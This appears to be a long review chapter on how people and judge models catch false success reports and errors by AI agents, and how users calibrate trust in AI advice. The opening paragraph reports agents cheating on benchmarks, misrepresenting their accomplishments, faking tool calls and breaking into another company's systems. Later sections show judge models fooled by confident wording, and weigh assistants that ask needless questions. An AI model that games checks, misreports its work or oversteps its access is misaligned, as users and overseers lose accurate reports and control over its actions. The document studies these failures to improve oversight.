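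Smyth and colleagues summarise similar 2026 findings from METR. METR saw more cheating on its hardest tasks and recorded cases in which agents invented or misrepresented their accomplishments. It also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. The agents expected a grader to read the records of their work, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Most of the benchmarks in this section treat the agent's record as accurate, which would be unsafe with agents that behaved like this.

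### Using a model to check the report

Organisations that run many agents often have a second model read each agent's record and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on τ²-bench with five prompts. The measure was again the AUROC, here the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one.

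The best score for any judge with any prompt was 0.64, equivalent to a *d′* of about 0.5, which is less than half the sensitivity of Schuler's example aid. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, did not raise the best score.

Advani argues that the judges took confident language as evidence of success. Three of them rated runs that ended with wording such as "successfully" as more complete than runs that ended with an admission, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the outcome. But the language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, their best score was 0.54. There they seemed to take a long list of calls as a sign of success, even when none of the calls had changed anything.

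Advani did better with much simpler programs, statistical classifiers trained on runs with known outcomes. The classifiers counted words and pairs of words for τ²-bench, and calls for AppWorld. On tasks that had not appeared in the training data, one such classifier scored 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. Only the τ²-bench score measures how well a classifier can pick out false reports among true ones, because the AppWorld data contained only failures. On AppWorld, the classifier distinguished false successes from admitted failures, which a user could do perfectly by reading the status the agent had recorded.

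If an organisation had people check the tenth of success reports that the τ²-bench detector rates most suspicious, they would find 72 percent of the false successes, according to Advani, and half of the flagged reports would be false alarms. These figures imply that about 98 percent of the unchecked reports would be true, compared with 93 percent of all success reports, which makes the check worthwhile.

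Advani also states that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human checking. This comparison is unfair to the judge because about half of the runs in its test were false successes, compared with about 7 percent in the detector's. If half the reports are false, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of the reports can find only about a fifth of the false ones. On the standard bell-curve model, a judge with an AUROC of 0.64 that flagged the same share would find roughly 20 percent of the false successes in the detector's test, so the detector's real advantage is nearer to three or four times. The AUROC does not depend on the mix of cases, so the difference between the detector's 0.83 and the judge's 0.64 is unaffected.

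The detector learns the vocabulary of one kind of work, and its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new domain restored most of the loss. Advani also rewrote honest admissions of failure in the confident style of a success report, and the verdicts of both the detectors and the judges changed in 20 to 25 percent of cases.

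Newer models are much better judges, at least on coding work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gave GPT-6 Astra 409 reports with records of the underlying work, and compared its verdicts on 2,356 claims with human annotators' verdicts. The researchers first asked the model in one sentence to find unfaithful claims. They then tried a prompt that specified which kinds of false claim to look for and told the model to compare each claim with the record.

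| Instructions to the judge | False or unsupported claims found | Alerts that were right | Approximate *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 60% | 79% | 2.0 |
| Check each claim against the record | 87% | 91% | 3.1 |

Both versions did far better than Advani's judges. A stronger model is one likely reason. The task was also easier, since checking a single claim against a record is simpler than deciding whether a whole conversation has left a database in the right state. In one case, a coding agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. Only the careful version detected this. However, it was sometimes too strict. When an agent claimed that a standard installation command had created a file, the careful version rejected the claim because the agent had not looked for the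 file afterwards.

Judges can also err mainly by rejecting too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. In half of the cases the restaurant broke one requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed this. They rejected at least 99 percent of the bad recommendations on average, even when a detailed account of the work included a false claim that the broken requirement had been verified.

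More detailed accounts made some of the judges reject good recommendations. The most affected judge's rate of such false alarms rose from 58 percent with no account to 96 percent with the most detailed one. This happened partly because the reviews did not state which restaurant they described, so a judge could not confirm the claims in the account. Labelling the reviews cut the false alarms sharply. The two Claude models among the five judges hardly changed. In signal-detection terms, the longer accounts lowered the affected judges' threshold for raising an alert without changing their ability to spot an error.

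Chen and colleagues' result does not contradict Advani's, because judging from one decisive review is easier than working out from a long customer-service conversation whether the right changes took place. A better judge will not help if the evidence is missing from the record or the agent has faked it. The safest check is to inspect the database directly, as the benchmarks do.

### Needless questions

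An agent could avoid most false successes by asking about everything, so a fair test must also count needless questions. Olieslagers and colleagues counted them in their study of assistants that run everyday errands. In some tasks, the assistant could easily do something the user had not agreed to, such as sending a message the user was only considering. Each of these tasks had a control version that differed in only one detail, which made it right to go ahead. A simulated user answered the assistant's questions and always said yes in the control tasks.

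The researchers work for Wajo, which sells Fo, one of the assistants they tested. Fo is a model in a harness designed for errands, with guardrails that hold back a doubtful message until the user approves it. The other assistants were models with the same tools but only basic instructions.

| Assistant | User's replies per trap | User's replies per control | Clear harms in traps |
|---|---|---|---|
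| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.23 | 0.06 | 27 of 169 runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 15 of 174 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.19 | 34 of 175 |
| Fo without its guardrails | 0.77 | 0.40 | 5 of 173 |
| Fo | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0 of 172 |

The basic assistants rarely asked needless questions. GPT-5.6 Sol needed a reply in about one control run in 17, assuming no run needed more than one. Fo needed more than twice as many replies in the controls as any basic assistant, and it also asked more in the traps, which is consistent with a lower threshold for asking. The guardrails accounted for very few of Fo's extra questions in the controls, adding only 0.02 replies per run. GLM 5.3 Flash asked the most questions of the three basic assistants but also did the most harm, so it may have been asking about the wrong things.

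Wajo's researchers decided which violations were clear harms, and the company benefits if Fo does well, so the right-hand column deserves more caution than the counts of replies. Some of the questions in control tasks were also reasonable, since a careful human assistant might ask before sending an email even if the answer is yes.

Whether Fo's questions are worth the trouble depends on how common traps are. If one errand in ten contains a trap, Fo would ask about 27 more questions per 100 errands than Claude Opus 5.5 under basic instructions and prevent about 0.9 more clear harms, or one harm for every 32 extra questions. The extra questions are worthwhile if the harm is a private diagnosis sent to a group of friends, but not if it is a slightly premature email to a removal company. About four in five of Fo's questions would come from errands where the assistant could have gone ahead without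 asking.

The simulated user read every question and answered it according to a fixed intention, so the results don't show how well the guardrails would work for someone tired of questions.

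## Experiments on advice from language models: do people learn how reliable it is?

The cost calculations assumed that people know how often an AI is right. In practice they have to work it out from its answers, and they mostly ask about things they don't know, which makes a wrong answer hard to recognise. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell a good adviser from a bad one after four short conversations. People could do this only if they saw the right answer after each conversation.

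### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

In the first three experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than an exact model of the Earth of the same size. They also rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and students in the first two experiments got only about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. For each question, the researchers told it which answer to argue for and to be as persuasive as possible, using false statements if necessary.

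The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched answers.

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth conversation was about a question the student had been unsure about. The adviser was right about it for roughly half of the students. The third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. Its last conversation was about the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser's last piece of advice was always wrong.

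| Adviser's record | Unsure, feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. (The difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance.)

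The 67 percent is not a good result, though, because everyone who switched in that experiment gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Feedback about a good adviser made students easier to mislead when the adviser erred. The students had reason to trust the fifth answer, since the first four were right. Very reliable alarms cause the same problem.

Students trusted the language model from the start, and feedback mostly worked by reducing that trust. In a fourth experiment, when the model disagreed with people in a first conversation, before it had any track record, they sided with it 83 percent of the time. After four right answers the figure was 90 percent, and after two right and two wrong it was 55 percent.

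### Why students learned so little without feedback

Someone who gets no feedback can still judge an adviser by comparing its answers with what they already know. Jones and colleagues deliberately made this comparison useless. Each student had confidently answered the first four questions, two correctly and two wrongly. The always-right adviser contradicted the two wrong answers and the always-wrong adviser contradicted the two right ones, so each agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. The advisers therefore looked equally good to a student who was sure of all four answers.

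Most people's confident beliefs are probably right more than half the time, so a bad adviser should be easier to spot in ordinary use. In an experiment from 2000, which Jones and colleagues discuss, people guessed the years of historical events and learned, without feedback, which advisers were good. One possible reason is that a very poor guess, such as 1450 for the US Constitution, is obviously wrong even to someone who doesn't know the date.

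Jones and colleagues' students did notice some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the no-feedback experiment, the always-right adviser persuaded 83 percent of the students who disagreed with it, and the always-wrong adviser persuaded 53 percent. Yet by the fifth conversation, noticing bad arguments had not changed how much students trusted their adviser. The researchers suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was bad.

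Even students who got feedback did not fully act on it. Those with the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61 percent of them accepted its last answer. As in Skitka's flight experiment, people said they trusted the aid less than their behaviour suggested.

### Fixed hints and human advisers

About half of the 420 students in the third experiment had no conversations and saw only a single line giving the adviser's answer without reasons. With feedback, 25 percent switched to the wrong answer if the earlier hints had all been right, and 6 percent if they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. Students therefore used feedback to learn how reliable the bare hints were, too. Conversation mainly made the adviser more persuasive, whatever its record.

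The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions to persuade. All 263 people who received advice got feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 83 percent of the time and with the human adviser's 65 percent of the time. In the last conversation, GPT-5 was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one (90 percent compared with 55), while human advisers were only slightly more persuasive with a perfect record (51 percent compared with 45).

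The quality of the arguments is a more likely explanation for this than a preference for advice from machines. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and human advisers often defended right answers with false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, and 53 percent of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. What participants guessed made little difference to whether they switched.

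The four experiments differ greatly from ordinary use. Participants had five short conversations in one session and no money at stake. The models were instructed to argue for false answers that they would reject if simply asked the question, which an assistant doesn't normally do, and they sometimes conceded. For example, the model conceded in 54 percent of the conversations in which it had to defend the claim that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5. Feedback was either immediate and certain or absent, whereas real users get some feedback, often late and ambiguous.

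### What participants in alarm experiments knew

The main alarm experiments gave participants the information that Jones and colleagues withheld from half of theirs. Dixon and colleagues told students after every trial whether they had been right, Manzey and colleagues told people exactly how often the system was right, and Bartlett and McCarley did both. So the finding that people adjust at least in the right direction to an alarm's predictive values comes largely from people who knew those values or had good evidence of them.

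Jones and colleagues' students more likely failed to adjust because they lacked feedback than because the advice persuaded them. Unlike an alarm, the advice made arguments, but students without feedback also failed to learn how good the bare hints were, and a hint is about as simple as a warning light. Users of agents, like the airline customer, often lack feedback too.

### Trust carried from one task to another

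Feedback on one kind of task can also mislead people about a model's reliability on another. The best-known early evidence of uneven performance is a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants with GPT-4 did much worse than consultants without it on a task chosen to be too hard for the model. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), that study coined the term "jagged technological frontier" to describe how models do well at some tasks and badly at others that seem similar. The experiment shows that skilled people can make errors by following a model on the wrong task, but it doesn't show that the consultants trusted the model because it had done well elsewhere.

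Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) ran a more direct test in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Each additional 10 points in a person's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task went with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' theorem requires.

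An example shows how these two effects combine. Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. It then gets only five of the next ten right. They should now expect it to be right 65 percent of the time (13 out of 20), but if they learned at half the proper rate, they would still expect about 72 percent. If they then moved to a new task, those extra 7 points would raise their starting estimate by 2 or 3 points. In this example, slow learning within a task causes a larger error than transfer between tasks.

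Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to judge a system afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because a system that checks grammar well is probably better than average at other language tasks, so some carry-over is sensible. How much depends on how strongly a model's abilities are correlated, which people seem to overestimate. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* also describes a 2024 study in which people used performance on one task to predict performance on another. They did this well for other people but poorly for language models.

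In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find that an AI's mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones. They had expected this difference, which would make sense if people judge an AI by human standards. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

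Participants bid an average of 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average was about 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, not a significant difference. Someone who expected the tool to keep working as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids fell by less than a third as much. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so, but it fits with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found.

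### When the AI declines to answer

An AI can avoid some errors by not answering. In the comparison with alarms, not answering counts as an alert, and too many needless alerts should make people take later ones less seriously. They may also change how people treat the answers the AI does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose.

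Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. One group got advice on every decision. The other saw "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. The researchers had told this group that the AI gave advice when it judged that its input would help, but they picked the two decisions at random. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned whether their choices had been right. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended an option the participant had not chosen.

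| Self-rated financial expertise | Accepted the advice: AI always advised | Accepted the advice: AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73% | 68% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two rows, although the fall from 73 to 68 percent could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have kept self-described experts from losing interest in the advice. When their own first answer was wrong, experts whose AI always advised accepted its correction 57 percent of the time early in the session and 41 percent later. Among experts whose AI sometimes declined to advise, acceptance rose from 61 to 67 percent.

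Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of weighing advice against their own judgement, and that an occasional silence from the AI gives them a rest. Experts with the selective AI did report less mental effort, but in the researchers' analysis the reduced effort accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Another possible cause is that, in place of the two silences, the other group got advice to pick a different option even when their own choice was already good, which could have annoyed them. However, the researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement later accepted less advice.

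The AI would have given sound advice every time, so each time it withheld advice was a false alarm. Because participants couldn't tell that these were false alarms, the experiment doesn't show how people respond when an AI declines a question it could obviously have answered.

### More detail led to more agreement

Accepting advice in that experiment was always safe, but in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a quarter of the advice was wrong. The researchers asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and gave them an AI's verdict. Some people saw only the verdict. Others also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, a written explanation, or both.

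| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 67% |

The fuller displays led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. If following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.3 with the verdict alone and 0.4 with the fullest display. Decisions improved by five points because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right only half the time, and people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, they would have made 56 percent of decisions correctly with either display.

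When the separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, people trusted the verdict more, but they did not react when the assessments conflicted. The agreement misled them, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time in both situations. In most real systems, agreement is probably a sign that the verdict is right, so the participants' assumption was reasonable. Their failure to react to conflict is harder to excuse, since they could not have known that the AI was just as accurate when its assessments conflicted.

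All four groups did worse than the AI alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people deal with false answers, describes a similar result in medicine. Members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. They identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their usual sources.

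### Independent judgements instead of advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured how well people distinguish good AI advice from bad, using ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. When the advice contradicted their own first answer, people switched to it 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong. These averages imply a *d′* of about 0.4 and a strong general reluctance to switch.

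Jones and colleagues' students were much more willing to change their minds than Berger and colleagues' participants. One reason may be that the advice in Berger and colleagues' main comparison was only an answer or a probability, with no argument. Those of Jones and colleagues' students who saw only a fixed hint were also reluctant to change their minds.

Since people are poor at judging advice, Berger and colleagues propose that they shouldn't see it. A person and the AI each judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without knowing what the AI concluded. If *H* is the chance that a person is right and *M* the chance that the AI is right, and all judgements are independent, the method is right with probability

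*HM* + *H*²(1 − *M*) + *HM*(1 − *H*)

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With *H* at 0.70 and *M* at 0.80, the result is 0.83, slightly better than the AI alone. The corresponding figure is 0.75 for a person who sees the advice and switches as often as people did in Berger and colleagues' data.

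In the real data, people and the AI tended to find the same cases difficult, so second opinions were less useful than the formula implies. Out of 100 cases, the AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21, and the reverse was true in about 13. The averages give these results for the 34 disagreements:

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total right |
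|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without the advice | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI, every time | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The second person does better than the advised person, mainly by confirming more of the AI's right answers. In Berger and colleagues' full analysis, the method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than advice on average, and at least slightly better in all ten datasets. But simply taking the AI's side would have done about as well on average (last row), so the method's main attraction is that a person has approved every decision, which law or professional ethics may require.

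The method also takes a lot of human work. The first person has to judge every case without help, and between 22 and 49 percent of cases need a second person. It works badly when people are not good at the task themselves. People spotted fake hotel reviews only 51 percent of the time, and on that task some displays that combined the AI's verdict with an explanation did better than the method. Much of the advice in the data came from older statistical classifiers, and every task had two possible answers. This kind of voting has no obvious equivalent for an agent that writes a program, because two people and an agent would each write a different program.

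### Warnings, hedges and sources

Most chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Like an alarm that always sounds, the warning accompanies right and wrong answers alike, so at best it makes people more cautious about everything. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, the sentence "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular falsehoods they saw.

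More specific information looks more promising, although there is less evidence about it. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. People also accept fewer wrong answers if the answers cite sources or visibly contradict themselves. Explanations alone can lead people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, as may have happened with the used cars. Blanchard and colleagues reason that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it seem complete.

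Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" could help people decide which answers to check if the model hedges mainly when it is wrong. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* showed only a weak tendency to do this. In a 2024 experiment with medical questions, first-person expressions of doubt reduced overreliance, but people with the AI still answered less accurately overall than people without it, according to Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) in *The Decision to Verify*.

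Yazan and colleagues tested whether making answers easy to check prevents overreliance. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a web search one click away. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six. With the participants' consent, a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Participants still relied too much on the chatbot. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and how much they checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the particular answer. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis than when it gave the same answers in a neutral tone.

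Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but those who visited ordinary websites were not. The people who sought a second AI opinion may have been better at finding information. The questions also put web searches at a disadvantage, because the researchers took each of the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results. For example, when asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, the chatbot named Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins. Anyone who looked this up could easily have found the same mistake.

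## Experiments in which people check an agent's work

An agent can record every page it opens and every button it clicks, so a person can check how it reached a result as well as the result itself. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether such records help people find errors in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

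### Errors in everyday tasks

Participants in the first study gave the agent three tasks at once. They could watch it work, edit its plan, take over the browser or have it try again.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

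These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The scoring was also generous. Only one recipe list was fully correct, but the researchers accepted four others as good enough.

In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant would have seen the mistake by looking at the cart.

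The aquarium errors were harder to spot. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it without checking.

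The study shows how many errors got past the person and the agent together, but not how many errors people prevented, because the researchers did not also run the agent alone.

### Three ways to summarise the work

Participants found the agent's record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. The Flowchart showed the main steps in order. The Citation display was a short text explaining the answer, with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge finished work and could also open the full record.

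| Display | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time to judge | Participants' estimate for doing the task by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min | 7.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min | 7.7 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min | 7.1 min |

The Specification looks best, but each display was tested with its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong results. The differences in the first column could therefore arise because some of the six wrong answers were harder to spot than others. Overall, participants caught about half of the errors.

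Checking took participants almost as long as they thought doing the whole task themselves would take, and with the Specification it took longer. The comparison is rough, because the checking times include thinking aloud and writing reasons, and the scale for the estimates stopped at "10+". But in the cost model, a check that takes as long as the task is never worthwhile.

The Specification also had a weakness that better design alone would not remove. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, for example because it had overlooked an error, the checklist showed the user a tick.

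### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the usual display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each and could use the web freely.

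| Measure | Usual display | New display | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Like the effect sizes in the pooled studies, *g* measures a difference in units of standard deviations. Participants who caught an error did so 41.2 seconds faster with the new display, and the standard deviation of these times was about 61.7 seconds. Dividing 41.2 by 61.7 gives 0.67, which the correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. The sign is negative because the new display took less time. Over all judgements, including those in which participants missed an error or the result was right, participants were only 12 seconds faster with the new display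 (*g* = −0.29).

Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because participants rejected fewer right results, not because they caught more errors. The published averages imply that they accepted all 24 right results with the new display and 22 with the usual one, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results, or 54 percent, with either display.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the usual display, participants were less confident when they accepted a wrong result (3.6) than when they accepted a right one (5.0), so their doubt gave them some idea of which results to recheck. With the new display, their confidence was about the same for wrong results (4.8) and right ones (4.7), so doubt no longer helped them tell the two apart. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed.

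All these figures are uncertain. The intervals for accuracy and speed include zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. The intervals for speed and confidence are probably also too narrow, because one person could contribute two judgements to the same average. With only 24 wrong results per display, the true share of errors caught could differ by almost 30 percentage points in either direction. The study gives no evidence that people catch more errors with the new display, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

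The conditions may also have made people check better than they usually do. Many participants redid the task on the web, which could have hidden a difference between the displays, and several said they would not make that effort in daily life. Half of the agent's results were wrong, and Skitka's flight experiment suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

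When participants in the study of summaries accepted a wrong result, their most common reason was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 gave this reason at least once. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. Others were reassured by the mere presence of evidence, such as a screenshot for each requirement.

A sensible process can still produce a wrong answer. In one task, the agent had to find the worst-rated series starring Ted Danson that had run for more than one season and was available on Amazon. A sensible approach is to list Danson's series, drop those with a single season, check which are available and compare the ratings. The agent answered *Mr. Mayor*, but the right answer was *CSI: Cyber*. A summary of those steps would look the same whether the agent had compared every series or skipped one.

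A process that looks reasonable may be only weak evidence that an agent's result is right. Suppose an agent gets 70 percent of tasks right, and its process looks reasonable in 95 percent of the tasks it gets right and 80 percent of those it gets wrong. By Bayes' theorem, a person who sees a reasonable process should raise their estimate of the chance that the result is right from 70 percent to only 73 percent. An odd process is much stronger evidence, and should lower the estimate to 37 percent.

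Participants did catch some errors by looking at the agent's process. In a task about hikes recommended by people with children, one participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. Reviewing the steps can show that one is missing, but it seldom shows that the agent carried one out badly.

People use an agent's process to make sense of its result, so hiding the process doesn't solve the problem. Participants who used the Specification complained that it lacked context. They went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times for participants who used the Flowchart and twice for those who used the Citation display.

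A clearer record may help more once a person knows that something went wrong. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about a coding agent's work, and they did better with a visual display than with the agent's ordinary log. Some of the questions asked where an error was or what had caused it, so participants knew there was one, whereas participants in the Microsoft studies had to decide for themselves whether something had gone wrong.

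### Approving the plan and each step

People might be better at judging an agent if they took part in its work instead of inspecting it afterwards. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on the now very old GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a plan for an everyday task, such as booking a flight, and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. One group could only watch. A second could edit the plan, a third could approve, correct or replace each action, and a fourth could do both.

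Taking part did not help people know when to trust the agent. He and colleagues called trust calibrated if a person trusted a correct outcome or distrusted a wrong one. Trust in the agent's execution was calibrated in 64 to 66 percent of cases in all four groups. Trust in the plans was calibrated in only 50 or 51 percent of cases, no better than chance. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, people trusted about 87 percent of both the flawed and the good plans.

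The measure for plans is a little unfair, because a flawed plan can still work. Experts marked down the plan for paying a credit card bill, but the agent alone carried it out correctly 78 percent of the time, so trusting it was not foolish. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent could take only one action per step, so one transaction never happened unless somebody split the step. Among people who could not edit the plan, 52 percent of those who only watched trusted the outcome, as did 56 percent of those who could correct each action.

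People's involvement did change how often the agent succeeded:

| Task | Agent alone | People edit the plan and oversee each action |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 13% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 22% |
| Book a television repair | 44% | 52% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 75% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 90% |
| All six | 54% | 56% |

Involving people improved results on tasks where the agent usually failed and worsened them where it usually succeeded. This pattern is partly inevitable, since people cannot worsen the results of an agent that always fails. With about 60 people in each group, most of the individual differences could also be due to chance, but the statistical tests support three of them. Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange and did harm with the alarms, and overseeing each action helped with the trip, where the agent often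 chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

People did harm by changing plans that were already good. Experts rated the original alarm plan 5 out of 5, but the edited versions averaged 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. The cost model left out this kind of harm, so it makes checking look somewhat better than it is. Being involved also took more mental effort and made people less confident, yet they still could not tell good work from bad.

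### Checking a coding agent

Some programmers take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied how developers supervise coding agents. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, some treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

*Looks Fine to Me* measured the harm the second assumption can do. Its 36 participants each had a coding agent write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions, visibly failed the provided tests for two, and passed the tests but had a hidden defect for two. Although the instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39 percent). In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

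Participants had rarely just accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but the checks fell short at different points:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did any extra check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Understood that there was a defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

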